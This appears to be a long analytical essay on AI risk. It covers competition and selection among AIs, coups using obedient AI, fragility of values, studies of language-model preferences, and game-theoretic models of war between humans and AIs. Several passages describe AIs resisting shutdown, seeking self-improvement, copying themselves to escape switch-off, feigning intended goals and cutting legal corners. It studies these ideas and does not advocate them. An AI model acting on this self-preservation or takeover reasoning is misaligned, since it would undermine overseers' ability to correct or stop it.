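Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, argued against the production web that if the process were so dangerous, an AI that wanted to help its owner would presumably say so. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over 40 trillion dollars a year and China over 14 trillion, in a world economy of about 130 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing their own imminent deaths. Aligned AI advisers would warn their leaders and help draft an agreement. Shulman thought that aligning each AI reasonably well with its own user would remove most of the risk, unless the technology allowed tiny companies or countries to match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

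This is a strong reply to a story in which everyone dies, because no owner wants that, but the reply assumes that the advisers can foresee the disaster. Another participant in the discussion imagined governments that let AIs manage their military threats. The AIs honestly advise them to commit to automatic retaliation, but they are worse at this task than at others, and two sets of threats trigger a war that nobody wanted. Shulman replied that an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should not be terrible at forecasting such a war. The other participant was less sure that leaders would notice the weakness, since they might assume that a system better than people at most things was better at everything.

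Good advice also helps less when the harm falls on someone other than the person advised. Grace's businessman Bob buys his AI despite his suspicions about the distant future, and an honest adviser could confirm them without changing his mind. Bob's case is closer to gradual disempowerment than to the production web. If a chief executive asks whether to automate her company, an adviser may correctly tell her that it will raise profits and slightly weaken other people's influence, and that her competitors will do it if she doesn't.

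Aligned AIs could still help such people reach an agreement. They could negotiate quickly, check whether everyone was complying and find terms that human diplomats would miss. Kulveit and colleagues want AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests and can keep pace with competition. But they expect any agreement to involve giving up something valuable, which tempts people to break it. They also warn that countries which refuse to join could end up with the most powerful economies, while their citizens have the least power. Ordinary people would also need delegates as good as those of the companies and governments they were dealing with.

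Critch estimated a 10% or greater chance that competing societies would give up control of their technology step by step this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power. Kulveit and colleagues quote a much higher estimate he made in 2024, a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. These are one researcher's judgements and not the output of a model, but Critch expects companies to make their AIs obey and still considers competition the larger danger.

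### Selection among AIs

Owners may also fail to notice which kinds of AIs competition favours. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AIs will evolve whether or not anyone intends them to. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AIs will probably meet all three, because different companies will want different AIs, developers base new systems on old ones, and customers drop products that perform badly. A generation could also be very short, because programmers or other AIs can copy and edit software in minutes.

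Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, in the sense that they behave in ways that help their own kind to spread, often at the expense of others. This does not require selfish feelings. A lion that kills another male's cubs has no plan to spread its genes, but lions that do this leave more offspring. Hendrycks compares an AI instructed never to break the law with one instructed not to get caught. The second has all the first one's options plus a few illegal ones, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. He argues that even if some developers build AIs that care about people, less scrupulous AIs will outcompete them.

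The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, describes how selection changes the average value of a trait. If each new AI has the same trait as the one it copies, the change in one generation is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*,

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies made of each AI, and a bar marks an average. Let *z* be 1 for a law-abiding AI and 0 for one that cuts corners, and suppose that there are equal numbers of each. If companies make two copies of each law-abiding AI and three of each corner-cutter, the covariance is −0.25 and the average number of copies is 2.5. The change is −0.1, so the law-abiding share falls from 50% to 40%.

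Selfish AIs have no inherent advantage in the equation. If fines for breaking the law made corner-cutting AIs so expensive that companies copied each of them only once, the law-abiding share would rise to 67%. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this possibility. They compare AI development to breeding domestic animals, in which people choose which animals reproduce and can favour docility and obedience. The more people guide selection with such foresight, the less it resembles evolution in the wild, and even a ruthless market may not produce selfish machines. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would become dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human control. Boudry repeated the argument in Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026), where he also wrote that the argument from instrumental convergence depends on contested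 assumptions about the connection between thinking and motivation.

Domestication is a good answer to the fear that AIs will come to serve themselves, but it would not make them considerate towards their owners' competitors or neighbours. Breeders select for what they want, and some want guard dogs, which obey their owners and bite other people. A market that selected AIs for obedience would produce the obedient machines that this part of the argument assumes. If owners also let AIs design and choose the next generation, as Hendrycks expects, people would no longer be doing the selecting.

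### Seizing power with obedient AI

A few people could also use obedient AIs to take power deliberately. Rulers have always needed other people to enforce their orders, and Kulveit and colleagues explain how this restrains them. Soldiers and police may overthrow a government that badly mistreats their families, or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints and make it easier to stop a protest before it started.

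Suppose that a plot needs the help of 100 officers and that each is 95% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 will do so is about 0.6%. If obedient machines replace 90 of them, the chance rises to about 60%. The real figures would differ, because officers watch one another and tend to refuse together, and because some plots can survive a few refusals. But replacing officers with obedient machines would still make a plot more likely to succeed, and a country could do this without anyone plotting. Rivalry with other states gives an honest government reason to automate its army, and a less honest successor would inherit the machines.

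In this case the danger does come from differing values, but they are the plotters' values rather than the machines'. Making AIs follow orders more reliably would make the plot more likely to succeed, unless developers also limited which orders an AI would follow. An AI trained to respect the law, as Boeglin proposes, could refuse to help in a coup just as a conscientious officer would. But someone outside the ruler's circle would have to confirm that the AI had this training, because anyone planning a coup would want to remove it.

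### An AI that cares for everyone

Some who think values are the main danger would reply that they never wanted obedience. If AIs cared for everyone, they would refuse to help with a coup or to poison the water supply for profit. Companies could still compete, but their AIs would share a goal, so the AIs would have little reason to compete in ways that left people worse off overall. Apart from honest mistakes, most of the dangers described here would shrink or disappear even if laws and markets stayed as they are, as the necessity reading requires.

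Gradual disempowerment is a partial exception. AIs that cared for everyone might keep people healthy and rich while making every important decision for them. Kulveit and colleagues would still count this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends. Whether such AIs would avoid this depends on whether they regarded having a say in these decisions as part of a good human life.

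Whether caring AIs could compete successfully depends on the same costs as before. An AI that cares for everyone can invest patiently, trade as shrewdly as any other, and save its generosity for later. It loses ground when the profitable choice is one it won't make, such as dumping waste or deceiving a customer. Refusing costs a company little where courts reliably punish these acts, and the company stays near the bottom of the table above. But if courts are weak, refusing could cost a great deal, and Hendrycks would probably be right about which AIs spread.

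The harder problem is that owners may not want such an AI. Most people would like everyone else's AI to care for them, but would prefer their own to take their side. A company's impartial AI will sometimes give way to a competitor whose customers need the deal more, while the competitor's obedient AI never gives way in return. Each company therefore has a reason to choose an obedient AI, though all of them might be safer if none did. A government could require every AI sold in its territory to refuse to harm outsiders. That is a lower standard than full care, and it would apply to all companies equally. But the country's own companies could lose business to competitors in countries without the rule unless its main trading partners adopted it too.

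## Does a larger difference in values mean a larger danger?

A standard lower than full care for everyone might be enough, depending on how closely an AI's values have to match people's. Yudkowsky thinks even a small mismatch could ruin the future, while Hanson thinks people are sometimes better off when their neighbours want different things. Both could be right, because Yudkowsky imagines an AI that decides everything and Hanson imagines neighbours who have to pay for what they want.

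### Leaving one thing out

In January 2009 Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality reliably and in detail. He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time. Another might want the feelings people enjoy without caring whether they were about anything real, so it would feel that it had helped a friend when it had helped nobody. He claims that several such omissions would be fatal, but not that all of them would be.

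Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind needn't get bored, even though trying new things is useful. An efficient agent explores only as long as exploring helps, and then sticks with the best option it has found. A visitor who wanted only good coffee might try ten cafés and then always go back to the best one. Most people would still want a change, and Yudkowsky regards this wish for novelty for its own sake as a product of human evolution that other minds needn't share.

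Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a related worry mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about *L* features of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each feature has a lowest possible level. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only *J* of the features (*J* < *L*), and the robot pursues that goal as far as it can.

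If the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise the robot could give up a little more of that feature to gain more of a feature included in its goal. This may be tolerable if the lowest levels aren't very low. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the person's welfare can fall below any level if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough. The proof requires that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each extra amount of a feature matters less to the person than the last but requires at least as many resources.

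Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four scores, and limited space and attention keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement, because wellbeing is very hard to measure.

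Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises, reaching 20 when all four scores are 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though the two scores in the system's goal have risen throughout.

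*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites economists' work on a similar problem in employment, where employers reward what they can measure and so lead employees away from what the employers want.

These results concern features that a goal omits completely. A goal that includes every feature but weights them slightly wrong can do much less harm. For the same website, the table shows where the system ends up if it gives the four features different weights.

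| Weights on revenue, engagement, diversity and wellbeing | Final wellbeing | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 2.8 | 19.4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.1 | 0.6 | 17.9 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 17.3 |

Halving the weight on wellbeing lowers the total by only 3%. The loss is gradual because the other scores can make up for low wellbeing. If the community collapsed whenever wellbeing dropped below 2, a weight of 0.1 would be as disastrous as a weight of zero.

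Grace thinks that AI trained on many examples is unlikely to miss a value entirely. She compares Yudkowsky's examples to a child drawing a face from memory and forgetting the nose. Systems that learn from photographs almost never make that mistake, and a system that learned human values equally well might come close enough. She can't think of a slight difference in values, such as giving satisfaction a little more weight relative to joy, that would be catastrophic. But she accepts that a system might understand its training and only pretend to have the intended goal, in which case its real goal could be almost anything.

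Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies for an incomplete goal. The robot could leave everything outside its goal unchanged, though this is hard when nobody can list everything that matters. The person could also keep revising the goal to include whatever currently matters most. They prove that these revisions leave the person better off as long as some features still matter more than others and the robot doesn't waste resources. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react. In their model, using both remedies together eventually leads to the best possible outcome. The second remedy requires that the person can keep changing the goal, so much of the danger from an incomplete goal depends on whether people still have power over the AI.

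### Different tastes in a market

Hanson's argument is about agents who have to buy what they want. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he wrote that in some ways being outbid by the rich "gets worse as others get more similar".

Suppose there are 100 sea views for sale and 100 units of everything else. Humans have an income of 1 and spend half of it on views. AIs have an income of 99. If the AIs also spend half on views, a view costs 0.5 and humans get one. If the AIs spend only 1% on views, the price falls to about 0.015 and humans get about 34.

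| Share of AIs' income spent on views | Price of a view | Views humans get | Other goods humans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 34 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.6 | 4.8 |

Humans get more views but fewer of the other goods, which the AIs now want more. But if each doubling of either kind of good benefits humans equally, the second row is as good for them as having about four times as much of both. They also gain in the third row, even though they get fewer views, because the other goods become cheap. In this market, humans are worst off when the AIs' tastes are the same as their own.

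The example assumes that supply is fixed. If a factory can make a product more cheaply in large numbers, humans may benefit from richer neighbours who want the same product. The loss would also be more serious if the goods were necessities. If the 100 views were plots of farmland, a fall from 1 plot to 0.6 could mean starvation, and no amount of other goods would make up for it. The example also assumes that the AIs pay for the views instead of taking them.

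### When one AI divides everything

Now suppose that nobody has any property and a single AI divides all resources between humans and its own projects. It gives human welfare a weight *w* and its projects a weight 1 − *w*. Let *h* be the share humans receive. If welfare and projects both have logarithmic value, so that each doubling of resources adds the same amount, the AI maximises

*w* ln *h* + (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *h*).

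The AI stops shifting resources when giving humans slightly more would add exactly as much value as the projects would lose. If *w* is the weight it gives people and *h* is their share of the resources, this happens when *w*/*h* = (1 − *w*)/(1 − *h*), so *h* = *w*. An AI that gives people a weight of 1% leaves them 1% of the resources, which could be an enormous amount if it controls a galaxy.

If both values are linear, each unit of resources is always worth *w* to the AI when humans have it and 1 − *w* when the projects do. The AI gives everything to the side with the greater weight, so humans receive nothing unless *w* is more than one half. Raising *w* from 1% to 49% wouldn't help them, but raising it from 49% to 51% would give them everything.

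The mixed cases also depend on how much there is to divide. The table gives the amount humans receive when *w* is 10%.

| Value of human welfare to the AI | Value of its own projects | Humans' part of 1 unit | Humans' part of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 0.1 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 0 | 91 |
| Linear | Linear | 0 | 0 |

An AI with open-ended projects that cares less about each further gain in human welfare gives people a fixed amount and keeps any growth for itself. If that amount is 0.11 units, whether the outcome is tragic depends on what people need. *On the fragility of values* argues that an AI maximising the sum of our utility and some other goal could create a good world, provided that satisfying our part takes very little away from the other goal. On this view, values are fairly robust once someone has fully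 defined them, but the process of defining them is fragile.

A larger difference in values therefore has opposite effects under the two arrangements. With secure property and fixed supplies, a larger difference in tastes helps people, even if the AIs don't care about them at all. When one AI divides everything, people depend on its care for them. More care never hurts them in this example, but it may not help. An AI that gives people a weight of 49% is much closer to them in values than one that gives them 1%, yet if those values are linear, both AIs leave people with nothing. Yudkowsky's fear that almost right values are as bad as completely wrong ones fits this case, in which a single agent has all the power and always wants more.

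### How much people differ from one another

If small differences in values were always disastrous, people would have good reason to fear one another too. Grace writes that human values are more like a region than a point, and that even one person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went. Letting an AI with values in that region determine the long-run future would be no worse for you, on average, than letting other people do so. She adds that you could still lose a great deal if you had expected to control part of that future and would have used it far better by your own standards.

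Grace also describes another region, probably larger, of agents that have bad values but behave acceptably because of their incentives. Even evil people don't do anything very objectionable most of the time, because it isn't in their interest. She expects this region to be smaller for more capable agents, which fits Chalmers's doubts about relying on law.

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers Hanson's criticism that people who fear AI treat it as an alien "other", although future humans may also have values that we would dislike. Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism implausible, but he thinks the theory behind the idea that values are fragile makes it more troubling. According to that theory, two similar goals may lead to the same ordinary choices but to completely different ones when an agent can choose among all possible worlds.

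Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then end in different towns. For example, a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible and one who wants only to minimise suffering would both support a new hospital. But given control of the universe, the first might fill it with bliss and the second might leave it empty. The argument applies whether or not the agent is human. Some of Carlsmith's friends even approve of repeating perfect experiences or living in a simulation, which Yudkowsky gives as examples of a worthless future.

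If every small difference in values mattered this much, you couldn't trust anyone else with unlimited power. You couldn't even trust yourself tomorrow, because reading a book might slightly change your values. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks very many people would create a far better world than a paperclip maximiser would. He also suggests that if small differences among humans are harmless, this may be a clue about how much small differences in AIs matter.

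One reply is that people have more in common than they notice. Yudkowsky writes in *Value is Fragile* that readers who say they would welcome an alien future usually picture conscious beings who explore, trade and enjoy themselves. Their own values limit what they imagine, so they don't think of a universe full of paperclips. Political enemies may disagree about taxes and abortion, but neither side wants to end all conscious life. Carlsmith agrees that people have similar bodies, genes and ways of thinking, but he says nobody has shown that these similarities would survive extreme optimisation. He also thinks it convenient to assume, without evidence, that people would agree if they reflected for long enough.

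The other reply is that people are safe from one another partly because nobody has enough power to impose their values on everyone else. Carlsmith finds this important, and it leads him to suggest that alignment may be less about values than about how power is divided. This reply has more historical support, because people with bitterly opposed religions and politics have often lived in peace under laws that neither side could overturn alone, even though their values had not become any closer.

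A balance among AIs could still leave people out, as Hanson's critics warned. Carlsmith imagines AIs with goals such as maximising staples or thumbtacks that make peace with one another and get rid of people. He concludes that agents who care about good outcomes must keep at least some power, although they don't need to control everything.

A reader of his essay objected that the same reasoning would imply that ordinary population growth is bad. Growing from 800 million people to 8 billion adds many people with different values and reduces everyone's relative power, but the reader doubted that it made the average person worse off. The reader thought the same might be true of adding AIs somewhat more capable than people, unless they were warlike, weren't part of our culture or naturally joined forces against humans. This comparison suggests that powerful agents with different values aren't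 always a threat. But each newcomer in a growing population has about as much power as anyone else and needs to trade with them, so the comparison becomes weaker as the gap in ability between AIs and people grows.

### Measuring what AI models prefer

Researchers have begun to measure the preferences of existing AI models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They repeated each question, typically ten times, and swapped the order of the answers, because models without a clear preference often kept choosing the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome it stood for.

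They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain each model's choices. They assumed that the utility of an outcome varies around an average, *μ*, with variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μₓ* − *μᵧ*)/√(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

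If a model's answers were random or contradictory, no set of averages would predict them well. The predictions were more accurate for larger models, and the largest models gave circular answers, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, less than 1% of the time. Larger models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text.

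Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o implicitly traded about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Reassuringly, larger models generally disliked gaining power by force, but they were also less favourable towards futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. That matters for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, which requires people to be able to revise an AI's goal. However, Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that current models actively resist such changes.

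The exchange rates don't directly show how a model would divide resources. Mazeika and colleagues calculated them by fitting the curve *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. If *a* is 1 for two countries but *b* is 2.3 higher for one of them, the model would value one life in that country as much as ten in the other. But if the model could save 100 people, and the utilities for the two countries added up, it would do best by saving 50 in each, because *b* doesn't affect the division. The bias would matter most if the model had to choose one country or the other.

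Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a larger Llama model played the citizens and six of them voted on each question. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This suggests that developers can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target, but the experiment didn't measure how close the model came to real people's preferences.

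A more basic criticism is that a model's choices between sentences may not show what it would do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that *Utility Engineering* focused on stated preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) adds that the setting in which people use a model can change its preferences and values. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's answers changed little when the questions were reworded, translated or placed among software logs, but these checks used the same kind of forced choice.

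*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had set aside for testing. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. It therefore gives more support to the claim that models answer consistently than to the claim that their answers reveal what they work towards. The second claim is the one that matters for danger.

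*AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the original study, examined what the models seem to want for themselves, using self-reports on a scale from 1 to 7 and utilities for past and future experiences. The Center for AI Safety's *ML Safety Newsletter 20* describes the models' preferences as relatively consistent and sometimes surprising. These preferences are closer to tastes than to care for humans. A model that reliably prefers one kind of conversation to another might give human welfare a large weight or none.

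An AI that cared about someone would also need to know what that person wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models to put numbers on people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. No single utility function could reproduce the answers faithfully. An assistant with good intentions could therefore still make choices its user wouldn't want, depending on how it asked itself the question.

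*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares models with people using the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. It measures how far each model's answers are from the human average. The average distance between people is 0.527. Closed models, whose makers keep them private, were on average 86.7% further than this from the human average, and open models were 42.7% further. If anything, this comparison understates how unusual the models are, because people are typically closer to the average than to one another.

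Most of the leading models were closest to a type of person who makes up only 10.5% of the survey's respondents. *Do LLMs Have Values?* attributes this to training that favours the values people most approve of in public. Someone who gave half her income to strangers would also be far from the average, but few people would consider her dangerous for that reason.

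## When opposed interests lead to war and when to a bargain

An agent can have very different goals from people and still prefer not to fight them. Governments with opposed aims settle most disputes without war, because war kills people and destroys part of what both sides want. Political scientists have a theory of why some disputes end in war anyway, and writers on AI now use it to ask what would happen if humans and powerful AIs wanted the same resources.

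### The bargaining model

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) describes two people who can either agree on how to split 100 dollars or fight over the whole sum. Fighting costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning. It is therefore worth 30 dollars to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30. Similarly, two leaders may each believe that a war is worth fighting, but both would gain more from a deal that spared them the losses.

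The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this model to AI. Two sides, A and B, want the same pot of resources. War destroys a share *d* of it, and the winner takes the rest. If A wins with probability *p*, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. A will accept any share of at least *p*(1 − *d*). B must be left with at least (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), so A's share can't be more than

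1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

(Goldstein mistakenly omits the "1 −" at the start.) The shares between these limits form the bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. If *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.2, A can get anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

The distance between the limits is always *d*, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. A change in *p* moves the range towards the stronger side but doesn't narrow it. Neither side needs to care about the other. Their interests in this model are completely opposed, since each gains only what the other loses.

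### Whether differing values lead to war

In a 2024 forum exchange, Matthew Barnett, who had also questioned Dung's argument, used models like this one to argue against the idea that AIs with different values would attack people. Economists routinely assume that strangers, firms and countries care nothing for one another, yet their models rarely predict war as the normal outcome. Barnett concluded that peace depends on how much each side would lose by fighting and gain by trading, whatever the two sides value.

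Barnett asked people to imagine genetically engineered humans, or human minds copied onto computers, who had become far more capable than everyone else. Most people expected them to trade and compromise with ordinary humans. When he asked why AIs would be different, people usually answered that engineered humans and copied minds would share human values. Barnett replied that the economic models predict the same outcome without assuming shared values.

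The computer engineer Wei Dai answered that economists still disagree about what causes wars, so nobody has a strong reason to trust the simplest model. Humans and AIs could misjudge their chances of winning, or be unable to trust each other's promises. He also thought that people's concern for others must help keep the peace, since they have often fought even with that concern.

Barnett accepted that misjudged odds made war plausible but denied that war was the default. He also argued that empathy can't explain why the world has become more peaceful, since people presumably had it in 1500, when war was more common. He tentatively suggested wealth, trade, an older population and votes for women as reasons instead. Wei Dai replied that he had meant only that without empathy there would have been more wars, both then and now.

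Barnett's point about 1500 doesn't refute this. Cars had brakes in 1970 and have them now, so brakes don't explain why driving has become safer, but driving without them would be far more dangerous. Neither of the two had evidence of how many wars empathy has prevented. *The puzzle of war*, an explainer on Fearon's model, does list a change in values among the reasons large wars have become rarer. It argues that people now value life more, so they see war as a greater loss.

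### Misjudged odds

An information failure is a disagreement about who would win that leaves no division both sides would accept. In Wei Dai's example, the AIs think they have a 99% chance of winning and the humans think they have a 50% chance. The AIs won't accept less than 0.99(1 − *d*), and the humans won't accept less than 0.5(1 − *d*). One pot can satisfy both only if

1.49(1 − *d*) ≤ 1.

So no deal exists unless war would destroy about a third of the pot. Smaller disagreements do less harm, as the table shows.

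| AIs' estimate of their own chance | Humans' estimate of their own chance | Share war must destroy for a deal to exist |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | any |
| 60% | 50% | 9% |
| 80% | 50% | 23% |
| 99% | 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Fearon argues that a disagreement of this kind needs explaining, because two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate. They could then avoid war by telling each other what they know. But each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and proving its strength can reduce it. Before the 1904 war with Russia, Japan's leaders could not persuade the Russians just by announcing how good their forces were, because the Russians had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan. An AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would have the same problem, since engineers would fix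 the flaw as soon as they saw it.

Uncertainty can cause a war even if nobody is overconfident. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains that a side that offers more is more likely to get peace but keeps less for itself. Suppose *d* is 0.2 and an AI has either a 30% or a 70% chance of winning. The AI knows which, but people know only that the two are equally likely. The weak AI would accept 0.24 of the pot and the strong one 0.56. If people offer 0.56, they always get peace and keep 0.44. If they offer 0.24, half the time the AI is weak and accepts, leaving them 0.76, and half the time it is strong and fights, leaving them an expected 0.24. That averages 0.5, so they do better with the low offer, despite its 50% risk of war. A strong AI can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement to get the larger share.

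Goldstein thinks information failures are especially likely between humans and AIs. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't measure its chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought a war against AIs, and weapons designed to harm people may do nothing to machines. Developers have little insight into how an AI forms its plans, and AIs often act in surprising ways in unfamiliar conditions.

Goldstein recognises that all this could make the odds equally hard for both sides to estimate without making them disagree. But humans and AIs may also analyse the same facts differently, and he expects people to be overconfident. Many assume that AIs will always be docile, which amounts to putting the human chance of victory at 100%. Incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may correct that mistake.

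Better information won't prevent every war, though. Powell points out that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, which is longer than fighters usually take to learn each other's strength. In the 1930s Britain was at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. It became more willing to fight as it grew more certain of his aims, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

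### Promises that nobody can trust

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer a deal to war but can't trust each other to keep it. Wei Dai asked how humans who made peace with AIs could know that the AIs wouldn't take everything once they grew stronger.

Suppose there are two rounds, each with a pot of size 1. A war in the first round destroys 0.2 of both pots, and the winner takes what is left of them. Humans have a 0.7 chance of winning now, but their chance will fall to 0.1 in the second round. If they fight now, they can expect

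0.7 × (0.8 + 0.8) = 1.12.

If humans choose peace, the AI can give them at most the whole first pot now. In the second round, the AI will demand as much as it can, and humans will accept 0.08 because war would then be worth only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to them. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to humans, and they attack. They would choose peace only if their present chance of winning were below 1.08/1.6, or 0.675.

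The war is bad for the AI too. It can expect 0.48 from fighting, but even the best peace for humans would leave it with 0.92. It would be willing to promise them 0.2 of the second pot, which would raise their total to 1.2 and leave it with 0.8. But once it was strong, it could demand 0.92 instead, and humans would give in. Humans therefore attack now to avoid the peace they would have to accept later, even if they don't expect the AI ever to attack them. Fearon makes the same point about states in decline.

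The result also depends on which side has the advantage of making the demands. In Fearon's model, it is the side that is growing stronger. If humans could instead make a final offer in the second round, they would have to give the AI only what it could expect from war, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. They could keep 0.28, so peace would be worth 1.28 to them, and they would attack only if their present chance of winning were above 0.8.

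That advantage matters less when many rounds follow, because one generous first round can't make up for a long period of weakness. Powell shows that if both sides care enough about the future, the declining side will attack even when it makes all the offers, provided that

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. With *d* at 0.2, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half of everything or more, no fall is large enough.

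Goldstein gives several reasons to expect large shifts in power towards AIs. More data and computing power make them more capable, new abilities can appear suddenly, and AIs may help to improve AIs. A fast shift is especially dangerous because the weakening side has less time to find allies or reach an agreement. The side that is growing stronger may also foresee an attack and strike first. Goldstein's historical example is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

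Fearon doubts that a shift in power is usually enough to cause a war by itself. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia was becoming too strong, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands. Fearon thinks their fear made them much more willing to risk war, and that other causes, such as uncertainty about Russia's intentions, also helped bring it about.

AI could create the same problem between states. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state builds superintelligence. A state that expected to become helpless might attack while it still could. This is true even if its rival had perfect control of its own AI, because the state would fear what the rival could then demand.

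#### Deals that change the balance

Some deals would themselves shift power. Goldstein expects AIs to want the right to improve themselves and to resist being switched off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right would make the AIs somewhat stronger, and they could use that strength to demand more.

This may be too pessimistic. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory a state gains makes it stronger. The states never fight as long as a small concession changes the odds only slightly. In Powell's own version, war is certain only if a single concession changes the odds by at least *d*/(1 − *d*), which is 25 percentage points when *d* is 0.2. Humans and AIs might therefore be able to bargain in small steps, such as a modest upgrade in return for closer monitoring. An off-switch is harder to divide, because one that works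 only half the time may not protect anyone.

#### The advantage of striking first

Another kind of commitment problem comes from the advantage of surprise. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely trust the other.

Suppose *d* is 0.2 and whichever side attacks first has a 65% chance of winning. Each side can then expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 from a surprise attack, and no division of the pot gives both sides that much. A struggle over shutting down an AI could be similar. If people can switch it off only before it copies itself to other computers, both sides have a reason to hurry. Fearon found that even in July 1914, when leaders thought striking first was a great advantage, they didn't reason this way. He expects a first-strike advantage mostly to make other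 causes of war worse by narrowing the range of deals that can last.

### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's remaining cause, missing focal points, mainly affects how far a war escalates. A focal point is a solution that stands out, so that each person expects others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling noted that people who have to pick the same positive number without talking tend to pick 1. In war, coastlines, borders and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons can be focal points. For example, China and the United States fought each other in Korea without trying to conquer each other's territory.

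Goldstein illustrates the choice with a small game. The table gives the value of each outcome to the side choosing the row.

| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Each side does best if both hold back, but gets nothing if it holds back alone. With these numbers, each should hold back only if it is at least 50% sure that the other will.

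An army that spares enemy civilians can expect its own to be spared in return. AIs may have no civilians, cities or farmland, so people would have nothing comparable to spare. Data centres may also stand inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing other people. Biological weapons threaten people but not AIs.

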